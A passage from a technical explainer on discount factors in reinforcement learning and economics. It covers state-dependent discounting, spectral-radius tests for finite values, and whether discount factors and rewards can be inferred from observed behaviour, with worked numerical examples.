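In this second example, any finite number of steps on the high path is possible, so impossibility does not explain it. The discounted rewards from a long enough run exceed any limit. Pitis therefore has to give up bounded utility for possible trajectories, while keeping finite utility for prospects. This is reasonable if the agent chooses only between prospects, since no policy can guarantee a long run without a slip. It is harder to accept for someone who thinks outcomes have utilities independently of their probabilities.

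*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes work by the economists Stachurski and Zhang, who let the discount factor vary with the state and require it to be below 1 only on average in the long run.

A high discount factor can cause problems even when the best policy never uses it. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives an example in which an agent always has the same two actions. The safe action earns 10 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while the risky one earns −25 and has a factor of 2. Always choosing the safe action is worth 20. Choosing the risky action once and the safe one afterwards is worth −25 + 2 × 20 = 15, so the best policy never chooses the risky action.

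Now suppose the agent sometimes makes mistakes, choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Pitis also gives the agent a bonus for having a choice. When β is below about 0.38, the agent's value is no longer finite. At that threshold, the agent takes the risky action one time in three, so its average discount factor is (2/3) × 0.5 + (1/3) × 2 = 1.

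Horizon continuity excludes this example. Each repetition of the risky action doubles the importance of what comes afterwards, so the distant future never stops mattering. Pitis proves that if the future eventually stops mattering under every fixed policy, the agent has a finite value at every positive β. The slippery cliff meets this condition despite its factor of 1.2, because the agent cannot rely on staying there.

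The 2026 paper also changes which lotteries the independence axiom covers. The agent averages over chance events in the environment, but it does not have to treat its own random choices as lotteries. The agent can therefore value the freedom to choose without giving up the Bellman equation. But Pitis has to assume that the equation still holds when the agent has choices left to make, because the axioms establish it only for complete plans.

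### Are these the right things to compare?

Preferences over prospects are hard to obtain. An agent on the high path, for example, never has to choose between starting there and starting on the middle path. Pitis asks the designer to imagine choosing the agent's starting point from behind a "veil of ignorance", but he admits there is no obvious way to measure such preferences in practice. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider their approach simpler because finite trajectories can be listed one by one, while pairs of states and policies form a large continuous space.

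Trajectories have a different drawback, because they omit what might have happened. Someone who overtakes on a blind bend and meets no traffic produces the same trajectory whether the road is usually empty or usually busy. People may judge the two cases differently, so Pitis doubts that preferences over trajectories should satisfy the standard axioms without further assumptions.

Short clips of behaviour are easier to compare, but people's preferences between them can depend on what they expect to happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models these preferences by adding the expected value of the final state to the rewards in the clip. Someone who prefers a clip that ends on the middle path may expect the agent to jump down soon, so their answer reflects both what they want and what they predict.

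Despite these difficulties, two comparisons, each from a single starting point, are enough to rule out a fixed γ in the cliff example. On the high path, staying one step and then jumping is as good as a gamble with a 50 percent chance of jumping at once and a 50 percent chance of staying for ever. On the middle path, the gamble must give an 87.5 percent chance of jumping at once to be equally good. With a fixed γ, both chances would equal γ.

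### What a richer state can absorb

A more serious objection is that the state could include more information. Suppose the cliff walker's state also includes a multiplier that starts at 1. Each step on the high path multiplies it by 0.5/0.9, each step on the middle path multiplies it by 0.875/0.9, and the other actions leave it unchanged. The agent multiplies every reward by the current multiplier and discounts by a fixed 0.9.

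The first step on the high path now earns 25, the second 13.9 and the third 7.7, so staying on it forever is worth 50. Staying one step and then jumping down twice is worth 25 + 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) × 70 = 60. Every route from the start keeps its original utility. The ranking also stays the same at later dates, because the multiplier scales all the remaining routes equally.

The same method works for other preferences that satisfy Pitis's axioms, and it resembles the one used to update the weights of several objectives. In a related method from Bowling and colleagues, the designer who supplies the rewards discounts them in advance, and the agent only adds them up. The cliff example therefore shows that a fixed γ is insufficient for a given set of states, but that one extra number can make it sufficient.

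A drawback of the extra number is that the reward for a step on the high path now depends on how long the agent has been there, although its ranking of future routes does not. A learning program may have to discover that many of its states are the same situation on different scales. Utilities in different states are also no longer in the same unit. For example, jumping from the middle path to the low one was worth 80, but it is worth only 44 if the agent has spent one step on the high path first.

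Other violations disappear when the state records the right part of the past. An agent that wants to take different actions in two successive states violates Temporal γ-Indifference, because the better second action depends on the first. Recording the first action in the state removes the violation, as recording the last meal did for the person who likes variety. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds such a record into the consistency axiom. The agent ranks plans together with a summary of the past, which it updates at each step.

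A dislike of variation is harder to express with a fixed discount factor. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. Suppose it maximizes the average total minus three times the variance of the total. Its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, which always gives a total of 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to Temporal γ-Indifference and recommend a richer state. If the state records the first reward, an ordinary reward can produce this behaviour.

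But it cannot reproduce the agent's whole ranking. The agent values a certain total of 0 at 0 and a certain total of 2 at 2, but an even chance of the two at 1 − 3 = −2. Under expected utility, a lottery can never be worse than both of its outcomes. This preference violates independence, and adding information about the past does not change that.

Some goals also conflict with the standard axioms even when time is not involved. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward cannot represent goals that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops the continuity axiom and obtains a list of rewards in order of priority. A robot could then put avoiding injuries ahead of any amount of finished work, and consider the work only when choosing between equally safe options.

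*Beyond Scalar Rewards* applies the same γ to every reward on its list only because it assumes Temporal γ-Indifference with a constant γ. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) makes a similar assumption, called "Fixed Discount Indifference". Both papers add the constant factor as a separate axiom, beyond the requirements of expected utility.

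## How do state-dependent discount factors work?

A state-dependent discount factor is a separate number γ(s,a,s′) for each transition from a state s, through an action a, to a next state s′. The value of a state under a policy then satisfies

V(s) = E[r(s,a,s′) + γ(s,a,s′)V(s′)],

where the expectation covers both the policy's choice of action and the chance of each next state. The factor has to stay inside the expectation because it can vary with the next state. Suppose an action leads with equal chances to a state worth 10, with a factor of 0.9, or to a state worth 2, with a factor of 0.1. The future after this action is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 4.6 now. Multiplying the average factor by the average value would give only 3.

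The weight of a reward is the product of the factors on all the transitions before it. If the first three factors are 0.9, 0.5 and 1, the first four rewards have weights of 1, 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45. Two rewards at the same delay can therefore have different weights if the agent reaches them by different routes.

### Ending an episode with a zero

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually distinguish episodic tasks, such as games, which end and start again, from continuing tasks, which never end. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) gives both the same form. The environment consists only of states, actions and transition probabilities. The rewards and discount factors belong to the task, and several tasks can share one environment. A discount factor of 0 on a transition ends an episode, because it removes all later rewards from the sum.

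White's example is a chain of three states. Each step gives a reward of −1, and moving right from state 3 takes the agent back to state 1. The usual description of an episode adds a final state in which the agent stays forever and receives no reward. White instead sets the discount factor to 0 for the move from state 3 to state 1 and to 1 for every other move. If the agent always moves right, states 1, 2 and 3 have values of −3, −2 and −1, as they would with the added final state, and the agent can begin the next episode without leaving the environment.

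A discount factor that depends only on the state the agent enters would not work here. If entering state 1 always had a factor of 0, moving left from state 2 would also end the episode. That move would seem to cost 1, but its true cost is 4 if the agent always moves right afterwards. Adding an artificial state for each transition fixes this, but a problem with 100 states and 4 actions could then have up to 40,100 states.

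White also computed routes for a taxi picking up and delivering a passenger. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and turns carry a slightly larger one, especially with the passenger on board. With a discount factor of 0 on the pickup, the route didn't account for the direction the taxi had to drive afterwards, and the total reward was −8.0. With a factor of 0.1 on the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, the total was −7.7. When the factor of 0 applied whenever the taxi was at the platform with the passenger, instead of to the pickup itself, the taxi kept driving away and coming back, because each return discounted all later penalties to zero.

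With a factor of 0.1, the program will choose a route that adds almost 10 units of penalty after the pickup if it saves 1 unit before it. In theory, the program should have found the same route with a constant factor, but White reports that rounding errors led to worse routes in practice.

Discount factors of 0 are also useful for making predictions. Suppose the reward is 1 for hitting a wall and 0 for everything else, and the discount factor is 0 after a collision or a pickup and 1 otherwise. The value of a state is then the probability that the taxi hits a wall before it picks up the passenger. If the factor on a transition is random, the value depends only on its average, provided that the factor carries no further information about the future.

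### Patience that depends on consumption

As early as 1968, Hirofumi Uzawa proposed a model in which a person's discount factor depends on how much they consume, so people become less patient as they consume more. Epstein's 1983 equations have a similar form for uncertain consumption.

This assumption solves the problem that Becker and Boyd describe, in which a consumer with a fixed γ and a fixed interest rate saves or borrows without limit. At an interest rate of 5 percent, someone whose discount factor is above 1/1.05 ≈ 0.952 saves, grows richer and consumes more. This lowers their discount factor, and they stop accumulating wealth once it reaches 0.952. A common objection is that richer people seem to be more patient, not less.

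Stachurski and Zhang (2020) note in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* that economists often use Uzawa's form in models of open economies. The discount factors in those models are always below 1, so the usual theory applies. Factors above 1, which Pitis's axioms allow but Epstein's do not, need a different test.

### When are the values finite?

Suppose an agent alternates between two states, A and B, and earns 1 on every step. The discount factor is 1.2 on the step from A to B and 0.7 on the step from B to A. The Bellman equations are

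V(A) = 1 + 1.2V(B)
V(B) = 1 + 0.7V(A).

The solution is V(A) = 13.75 and V(B) = 10.625. These values are finite because each round trip multiplies the weight on future rewards by 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, which is less than 1.

If the factor from B to A is 0.9 instead, every round trip multiplies the weight by 1.08, so the rewards add up to infinity. The Bellman equations still have a solution, V(A) = −27.5 and V(B) = −23.75, although every reward is positive. A program that solves the equations without checking the discount factors would return these meaningless values.

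The general test uses the discounted transition matrix M. Its entry for states s and s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy, multiplied by the discount factor for that move. (If several actions lead from s to s′, the entry adds up their contributions.) If r lists the expected immediate reward in each state, the Bellman equation is V = r + MV. Substituting it into itself repeatedly gives

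V = r + Mr + M²r + M³r + …

The entries of M^n are the expected products of n successive discount factors, divided up by where the agent ends.

A number λ is an eigenvalue of M if Mv = λv for some nonzero vector v. The spectral radius of M is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. For a finite matrix, the powers M^n approach zero exactly when the spectral radius is below 1. The values are then finite for any rewards r and equal (I − M)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix.

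In the example, M turns a vector (v_A, v_B) into (1.2v_B, 0.7v_A). Applying M twice multiplies the vector by 0.84, so the eigenvalues are plus and minus √0.84, and the spectral radius is about 0.917. If the factors are 1.2 and 0.9 instead, the spectral radius is about 1.039.

If no factor is above 1, a simpler test is whether the agent has some chance, from every state, of eventually making a transition with a factor below 1. If it does, the values are finite. White relies on a condition of this kind. In the three-state chain, a single factor of 0 makes the values finite, although all the other factors are 1.

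Each policy has its own matrix, so testing one policy is not enough when actions affect the discount factor. For example, suppose the agent in state B can choose between a return with a factor of 0.7 and one with a factor of 0.9. Values are finite if it always chooses the first, but not if it always chooses the second.

### Discounting that works only in the long run

Stachurski and Zhang study agents whose discount factor depends on conditions the agent cannot influence. They replace the requirement that γ be below 1 with "eventual discounting", which requires some number of steps n such that, from every starting condition, the expected product of the next n discount factors is below 1. In the alternating example, n = 1 fails because the factor in A is 1.2, but n = 2 works because any two successive factors multiply to 0.84.

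Eventual discounting is equivalent to a spectral radius below 1 for the matrix that describes only the outside conditions. If every block of n steps multiplies the expected weight by at most q, where q is below 1, then k blocks multiply it by at most q^k, which approaches zero as k grows. Conversely, if the spectral radius is below 1, the expected weight approaches zero, so it must fall below 1 after some number of steps.

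Stachurski and Zhang show that the main results for a fixed γ still hold under this condition and some standard assumptions, such as bounded rewards. The best attainable values satisfy the Bellman equation, a best policy exists, and the agent can find it by choosing the best action in each state, given the values of the states that follow.

Repeatedly applying the Bellman equation to a guess still leads to the right values, but the error can grow at first. If the guesses for A and B are both wrong by 10, one pass changes the errors to 12 and 7, and a second pass changes both to 8.4.

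The order of high and low factors matters as well as their average. Suppose the agent stays in its current state with some probability instead of always alternating, and the factor is 1.2 on any step that starts in A and 0.7 on any step that starts in B. In the long run, the agent spends half its time in each state, so the average factor is 0.95 in every row below.

| Chance of staying in the same state | Spectral radius | V(A) | V(B) |
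|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.917 | 13.75 | 10.625 |
| 50% | 0.950 | 25 | 15 |
| 70% | 0.991 | 145 | 61.7 |
| 90% | 1.098 | infinite | infinite |

When the agent tends to stay in A, factors of 1.2 occur in long runs and multiply together. The values become infinite once the chance of staying reaches about 73 percent. If successive factors are independent, as in the second row, only the average matters.

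Stachurski and Zhang find the same effect in models where the logarithm of the discount factor fluctuates randomly around a long-run mean. In one case, the factor is typically about 0.95, and 94 percent of any deviation remains after one period. Doubling the size of the random shocks from about 1 to 2 percent raises the spectral radius from 0.965 to 1.006. A model can therefore fail the test even when its typical discount factor is well below 1.

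Economists vary the discount factor between households to help models reproduce the concentration of wealth, because more patient households accumulate more. They also vary it over time to help explain large swings in share prices. In a 2011 study of government spending, Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Sergio Rebelo used a temporary discount factor of 1.02. Households then want to save so much that the central bank would set an interest rate below zero if the model allowed it.

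In that study, the high discount factor of 1.02 lasts for another period with probability p and otherwise falls permanently to a value below 1. Eventual discounting requires 1.02p to be below 1, so p must be below about 0.98. The study considered values of p up to 0.82, well below this limit.

Other models are much closer to the limit. Stachurski and Zhang calculate a spectral radius of 0.9996 for a model of monetary policy published in 2019, so the expected weight on the future takes about 1,700 periods to halve. For a 2016 model of share prices, they estimate the corresponding number by simulation at about 1.013, which is above the limit. That model may still have a solution, because they have not shown that the condition is necessary for its more complicated utility function.

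*Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* (Toda, 2021) simplifies the proof for a finite number of outside conditions and lets the factor depend on the next condition as well as the current one. The usual proof tracks only the largest error in a guess, and that error can rise from one pass to the next. Toda tracks a separate error for each condition and shows that, after each pass, the list of errors is no larger than M times the previous list. If the spectral radius of M is below 1, repeated multiplication by M shrinks every error toward zero.

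Toda also applies the test to a share that pays a dividend each period. Each discount factor then includes the growth of the dividend, and the price-dividend ratio is finite exactly when the spectral radius is below 1. If the combined factors alternate between 1.2 and 0.7, the ratios are 12.75 and 9.625, each 1 less than the values calculated above, because the price excludes the current dividend. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (Sargent and Stachurski, 2024) includes the spectral-radius test in a chapter on discount factors that vary over time.

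### A fixed discount factor in disguise

Some varying discount factors only reflect a change of units. Suppose there is a positive number h(s) for each state and a fixed γ such that

γ(s,s′) = γh(s′)/h(s)

for every possible transition. Multiplying the Bellman equation by h(s) gives

h(s)V(s) = h(s)r(s) + γE[h(s′)V(s′)].

Substituting W(s) = h(s)V(s) turns this into an ordinary Bellman equation with the fixed discount factor γ and the reward h(s)r(s). The numbers h(s) work like exchange rates, converting utility in each state into a common currency.

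The two alternating states have this form, with γ = √0.84 ≈ 0.917, h(A) = 1 and h(B) = 1.2/0.917 ≈ 1.309. The reward is then 1 in A and 1.309 in B, and the agent discounts both at the same rate.

We can test for such a disguise without guessing h. Suppose all the factors are positive and the graph of possible transitions is strongly connected, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. Then suitable numbers h(s) exist exactly when the discount factors around every cycle of n steps multiply to γ^n.

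If h exists, the product of the discount factors around an n-step cycle contains each h(s) once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the h terms cancel and leave γ^n.

For the other direction, choose a starting state and give it h = 1. For any other state s, take a path from the starting state and let D be the product of its m discount factors. Define h(s) = D/γ^m. To see that the choice of path does not matter, take any route back from s to the start, with k steps and product E. The path and the return route form a round trip, so DE = γ^(m+k), and therefore D/γ^m = γ^k/E. The right-hand side depends only on the return route, so every path to s gives the same h(s). Extending the path by one step to s′ gives

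h(s′) = Dγ(s,s′)/γ^(m+1) = h(s)γ(s,s′)/γ,

which is the required equation.

The cycle test also explains why the cliff example has no fixed γ. Staying on the high path is a one-step cycle with a factor of 0.5, and staying on the middle path is one with a factor of 0.875. A single γ would have to equal both. The alternating example no longer has a fixed γ either if the agent can sometimes stay in A or B, because staying adds one-step cycles with factors of 1.2 and 0.7.

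Changing units doesn't change how policies rank from any given state s, because it multiplies all their values there by the same positive h(s). But it can change which starting state is worth more. Originally A is worth 13.75 and B is worth 10.625. After the change, A is still worth 13.75, but B is worth about 13.91. This comparison matters to a designer choosing where the agent starts, but not to an agent already in A or B.

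If that choice is part of the task, the graph is no longer strongly connected. Suppose an extra state leads to either A or B, with a factor of 0.9 either way, and the agent can never return to the extra state. The only cycle still passes the test, but no h works for all three states, because the factor for entering B would have to be 1.309 times the factor for entering A.

Some economic models keep a fixed discount factor b and multiply the utility at each date t by a random positive number Z_t. Stachurski and Zhang point out that this gives the same weights, up to a common scale factor, as a discount factor of bZ_{t+1}/Z_t, so Z corresponds to h here. If b = 0.95 and Z rises from 0.5 to 1, the discount factor for that step is 1.9. But if Z always stays between two positive limits, eventual discounting holds exactly when b is below 1, however much the individual discount factors vary.

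### Discount factors as chances of survival

If γ(s,a,s′) is between 0 and 1, an agent can treat it as the probability that the task continues on that transition, just as it can with a fixed γ.

White uses this connection to describe options, which are policies that a program follows until a stopping rule ends them. If an option stops with probability 0.3 when it reaches a certain state, the discount factor for entering that state is 0.7.

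The expected total reward is the same with discounting as with a risk of ending, but the transition probabilities are different. Suppose an action leads with equal chances to two states, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.1. If the factors are survival probabilities, the task continues only half the time, and when it does, the agent is in the first state 90 percent of the time. That would be the wrong prediction for the discounted task, where the agent reaches each state half the time.

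The two tasks also differ in risk, so a risk-averse agent would treat them differently. With a reward of 1 per step and a fixed γ of 0.9, the discounted total is always 10. With a 10 percent chance of ending after each step, the undiscounted total averages 10, but one time in ten it is only 1, and about 35 percent of the time it is more than 10.

If the policy is fixed and its values are finite, changing the units of utility can turn a factor of 1.2 into a survival probability. Let w(s) be the value of earning 1 on every step from s onward, and measure all utility in s in units of w(s). In the alternating example, the new factors are 1.2 × 10.625/13.75 ≈ 0.927 and 0.7 × 13.75/10.625 ≈ 0.906. In general, because w = 1 + Mw, the average new factor in state s is 1 − 1/w(s), which is below 1. When several next states are possible, some individual factors may still be above 1, but raising the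 probabilities of those transitions and lowering the others gives valid survival probabilities.

### Time as part of the state

A resolute agent's discount factor, d(t+1)/d(t), changes from date to date. This factor is state-dependent if the state includes t, the number of steps since the start. The product of the first t factors is d(t)/d(0), so these factors can reproduce any positive discount function as the agent sees it from the first date. A weight can also fall to 0 and stay there, as after a fixed deadline, but it cannot become positive again, because any product that contains a zero is zero.

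When the state includes the date, even a hyperbolic plan can be rewritten with a fixed discount factor γ. The date never repeats, so there are no cycles to restrict γ, and any value between 0 and 1 works if the reward on day t is multiplied by h(t) = d(t)/γ^t. However, the new rewards may grow without limit, so a γ below 1 no longer guarantees a finite total. With d(t) = 1/(1 + 0.2t) and γ = 0.9, for example, a reward on day 30 must be multiplied by 3.4 and one on day 100 by about 1,800.

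An endless task whose state includes the date has infinitely many states, which makes eventual discounting harder to satisfy. With k = 0.2, a 100-day delay starting on day 0 reduces a reward's weight to 0.048, but one starting on day 10,000 reduces it only to 0.990. No fixed number of steps discounts rewards enough from every starting date.

The same is true of d(t) = 1/(1+t)², even though its weights have a finite sum. A constant reward of 1 is worth about 1.6 at the start and about 101.5 at step 100, and its value keeps growing after that. Eventual discounting requires a single upper bound on the values of all states, and no such bound exists here, although each value is finite.

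State-dependent discount factors cannot describe an agent that restarts its hyperbolic discount curve each day. In the earlier choice between 100 on day 30 and 110 on day 31, with k = 0.2, the agent on day 0 discounts the step between those days by a factor of 0.972, but on day 30 it discounts the same step by a factor of 0.833. One transition cannot have both factors, and adding more information to the state does not help, because both would still apply to the same transition out of whatever state the agent is in on day 30.

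## Can the discount factor be inferred from what an agent does?

Bowling and colleagues showed that an agent's complete ranking of possible histories determines its discount factor, unless it is indifferent between all of them. But an observer sees only what the agent chooses, not how it ranks the options it rejects. If the observer doesn't know the rewards either, any discount factor below 1 can explain the agent's best policy.

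### One best policy, any discount factor

Pitis proves this for agents that satisfy his seven axioms. Let U\*(s) be the utility of following the best policy from state s, and U\*(s,a) the utility of taking action a first and following the best policy afterwards. Choose any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and define the reward as

R(s,a) = U\*(s,a) − γE[U\*(s′)].

A Markov decision process with this reward and fixed γ gives the same best policy and best values as the original preferences.

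To prove it, move the last term to the other side, which gives U\*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[U\*(s′)]. The best policy takes the action with the highest U\*(s,a), so

U\*(s) = max [R(s,a) + γE[U\*(s′)]],

where the maximum is over the actions a. This is the Bellman equation for the best policy under R and γ. With bounded rewards and γ below 1 it has only one solution, so U\* gives the best values, and the same actions attain the maximum as before. For each γ, no other reward reproduces all the utilities U\*(s,a), because the definition of R follows directly from them.

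In the cliff example, this formula gives the rewards calculated earlier for γ = 0.9. With γ = 0, the reward for each action is its entire utility, so jumping from the middle path earns 80 immediately. An agent that considers only its next reward would then act exactly like one that considers all future rewards.

The new reward preserves the utility of following the best policy and of departing from it for one step. It doesn't preserve the ranking of policies that depart from it repeatedly. Pitis derives an exact formula for the error. If an agent repeats one action and stays in the same state for ever, the formula reduces to

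true loss = [(1 − γ)/(1 − Γ)] × loss in the model,

where Γ is the agent's true discount factor for that action, and each loss is the difference from the best policy. With γ = 0.9, staying on the middle path for ever loses 100 in the model (80 minus −20), and so does staying on the high path (70 minus −30). But Γ is 0.875 on the middle path and 0.5 on the high one, so the true losses are 80 and 20. This matters if the agent can't find the best policy and has to settle for another one. Pitis suspects that this may be true of every intelligent agent whose preferences are complex enough.

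### Changing the delay

The reward R in Pitis's formula depends on U\*, which depends on the environment. Two explanations that agree in one environment can therefore disagree in another.

Suppose a patient agent with γ = 0.9 expects a reward of 2 in five steps, and an impatient agent with γ = 0.5 expects a reward of 37.8 in five steps. Both prospects are worth about 1.18 now, so each agent would take an immediate reward instead only if it were larger than 1.18. An observer who doesn't know the size of the delayed rewards can't tell the agents apart from these choices.

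If we shorten the delay to three steps and offer each agent 3 immediately, the patient agent takes the 3 because waiting is worth 1.46 to it, while the impatient agent waits because waiting is worth 4.72 to it.

The observer can also calculate γ from the smallest immediate reward that each agent accepts, because shortening the delay by two steps multiplies this amount by 1/γ². The patient agent's minimum rises from 1.18 to 1.46, a factor of 1.23, so its γ is 0.9. The impatient agent's minimum rises by a factor of 4, so its γ is 0.5. The observer doesn't need to know the size of the delayed reward, only that it stayed the same.

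This method requires the observer to measure the immediate rewards in units of utility. An observer who knows only the amounts of money cannot determine γ, as in Fishburn and Rubinstein's choices between single dated gains.

Watching the agent for longer doesn't help if each reward can arrive on only one date. Rescaling the rewards by date can then make any γ fit, as it did when the state included the date. Replacing a γ of 0.9 with 0.5 requires multiplying a reward on day t by 1.8^t, so a reward of 2 on day 5 becomes 37.8. If the same reward can also arrive on day 3, this fails because the reward would have to be 11.7 on day 3 and 37.8 on day 5.

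### Repeated choices in economics

Economists face the same problem when they study decisions such as when to replace a machine or whether to keep a job. They often use dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person repeatedly chooses from a short list of options to maximize expected discounted utility. Each option's utility has one part that depends on the observed state and a random part that only the person sees. The random part explains why people in the same state make different choices.

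In the most common version, the logit model, the probabilities of choosing option k and a reference option 0 satisfy

ln(p_k/p_0) = u_k − u_0 + γ × (difference in expected future value),

where u_k and u_0 are the observed parts of today's utility. The left-hand side comes from data, but the researcher has to divide the right-hand side between the present and the future.

John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone do not determine γ in these models, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar gave a more general result in 2002. Abbring and Daljord (2018) explain why in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. A researcher can choose any γ from 0 up to 1, set the utility of the reference option to zero in every state, and calculate the future values from the observed probabilities of choices and transitions. The utility u_k is then the part of ln(p_k/p_0) that the future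 values don't account for. This model fits the data exactly, so more of the same data would not determine γ.

Many researchers therefore assume a discount factor, such as 0.95. This is harmless for describing past choices, but it can distort predictions of how people will respond to a policy that changes when they pay or benefit.

A better approach is to find two states that differ in their future prospects but, by assumption, not in today's utility. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction.

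For example, suppose people decide each day whether to continue a project or quit for good, and continuing takes the same effort today in state A as in state B. People who continue from A quit the next day 10 percent of the time, while people who continue from B quit 50 percent of the time. If quitting is always worth 0, the value of having tomorrow's choice in the logit model is minus the logarithm of the probability of quitting tomorrow. This is 2.30 after A and 0.69 after B, a difference of 1.61. Suppose the odds of continuing today are 8 to 1 in A and 2 to 1 in B, so their logarithms differ by 1.39. Since today's effort is the same, this whole difference must come from the discounted value of tomorrow's choice. Then 1.39 = 1.61γ, and the discount factor γ is about 0.86.

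This calculation gives a single answer because quitting ends the problem. In general, the future values depend on γ, so several discount factors may satisfy the equation. Abbring and Daljord prove that an exclusion restriction usually narrows γ to a finite set, apart from possible values very close to 1. In one of their examples, both 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same data. The two states differ in future value by about 0.12 if γ is 0.34 and by about 0.04 if γ is 0.95. Multiplying each difference by its discount factor gives the same effect on choices, about 0.04.

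More than one exclusion restriction can determine γ uniquely, since the true γ must satisfy all the resulting equations. The restrictions also make the model testable. The unrestricted model can fit any choices, but with the restrictions, at least one assumption must be wrong if no γ satisfies the equations.

Magnac and Thesmar had proposed a different restriction that gives a single γ whenever future prospects differ enough. It requires the difference in value between two particular sequences of choices to be the same in two states. Abbring and Daljord object that this difference already includes future utility, so a researcher can rarely tell whether the assumption is true. They also point out that other economists have often cited the result as if it concerned only today's utility.

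Medicare Part D, the American drug insurance programme, provides a more realistic case. Patients in one study paid 25 percent of additional costs until their total for the year reached $2,510, and then 100 percent until it reached $5,726. Patients who look ahead would start cutting back as they approached the $2,510 threshold late in the year, while completely myopic patients would cut back only after passing it. If a prescription has the same immediate utility at two levels of past spending below the threshold, a difference in how often patients fill it is evidence about γ.

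All these calculations depend on the assumed distribution of the random part of utility, which fixes the unit in which the model measures utility. Abbring and Daljord cite a proof by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang that, with only very weak assumptions about this distribution, every γ between 0 and 1 is possible again.

Economic theory about the payoffs can also help identify the discount factor. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) uses restrictions on the shape of the payoff function to estimate it together with the discount factor, including in games between firms. For example, assuming that a firm's profit falls when more rivals enter its market would rule out any γ that fits the data only if profit rises. If the theory is wrong, the estimates may be wrong too.

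### Learning rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the computer science version of this problem. A program observes an agent's behaviour and tries to infer the reward the agent is maximizing, usually with a discount factor the programmer chose beforehand. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that the two fields use the same model. In both, the agent chooses better actions more often, and the probabilities depend on the actions' values in the same way.

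Even with a known γ, the reward remains uncertain. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that receives a bonus for randomness, with strength λ. Let π(a|s) be the observed probability of action a in state s. For any function v(s), the reward

R(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

produces exactly the observed behaviour, and v(s) is then the value of state s. A task with three states and two actions has six rewards, but the behaviour supplies only three independent probabilities, one for each state. The three values v(s) remain free. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, Magnac and Thesmar had already proved essentially the same result for economic models.

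Cao and colleagues show how two sets of observations can remove this freedom. The observations can come from two agents with the same reward but either different known discount factors or different environments. Subtracting the formula for one agent from the formula for the other eliminates the reward and leaves linear equations for the values v(s). If the discount factors or environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which does not affect behaviour.

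The method fails if the agent's actions never change the next state, because discounting then doesn't affect its choices, however different the discount factors are. Even when the method works in principle, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the reward if the equations are nearly redundant.

A program may not need to know the exact reward to predict behaviour in a new environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of both fields, reports a proof that observations from sufficiently varied environments can be enough for this even when they don't fully determine the reward.

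In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) try to learn the discount factors as well as the reward. They assume that several experts share one reward but plan different distances ahead. In an intensive care unit, for instance, some doctors take patients off a ventilator sooner than others, which might reflect a greater concern with immediate changes in the patient's condition.

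One method starts with a proposed discount factor for each expert and finds the reward that best separates the experts' actions from the alternatives. It then uses the result to choose better discount factors, and repeats. A simpler version failed because it could give several experts the same discount factor, and a single discount factor could not explain why they behaved differently.

Yao and colleagues prove that, under one of the standard methods, if the assumed discount factors are wrong, either no reward explains all the experts' behaviour, which reveals the mistake, or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may be wrong. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors could explain the behaviour. This is encouraging, but it assumes that the experts want the same thing. Two doctors may also treat patients differently because one worries more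 about infection, and the program would wrongly treat this as a difference in patience.

### Agents that change their plans

The agent in the gym example discounts hyperbolically. An observer who sees it buy a membership and then go home might conclude that it is naive and intended to exercise, or that it likes owning a membership and dislikes exercise.

The table compares the true reward with two false ones, using the same hyperbolic weights as before.

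| Reward for buying, exercising and the later benefit | Naive hyperbolic agent | Sophisticated hyperbolic agent | Exponential agent, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −16, 30 (true reward) | Buys, then goes home | Goes home at once | Buys and exercises |
| 1, −1, 0 | Buys, then goes home | Buys, then goes home | Buys, then goes home |
| −1, −1, 0 | Goes home at once | Goes home at once | Goes home at once |

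Suppose a program observes the naive agent, is given its discount function, and infers the false reward in the second row. This reward explains the behaviour perfectly, because under both it and the true reward, the naive agent values buying at 1 more than going home, and later values exercising at 1 less than going home. Even if the agent sometimes makes mistakes, it makes them equally often under both rewards. But if the program uses the false reward to advise a patient exponential agent, it recommends buying a membership and never using it. The reward in the third row causes the same problem for a program that observes the sophisticated agent.

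Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is general. They assume that an agent chooses actions at random, favouring better ones, and judges them either naively or with its later choices in mind. For each kind of agent, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when switching from one to the other changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount. This amount can vary freely from state to state. One can always construct a reward to match by working back from the end of the task, adjusting each reward to compensate for the changes after it. In the gym example, both false rewards lower the value of the final state by 30 and leave all the other values unchanged.

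The ambiguity is harmless if the program only wants to reproduce the same agent's behaviour in the same task. Skalse and Abate show that it matters when the program applies the reward with a different discount function:

- If two discount functions differ at any delay that could occur in the task, there is an environment in which the behaviour of an agent using one of them never determines the behaviour of an agent using the other. Every reward has a false counterpart that fits the observations but gives a different policy under the other function.
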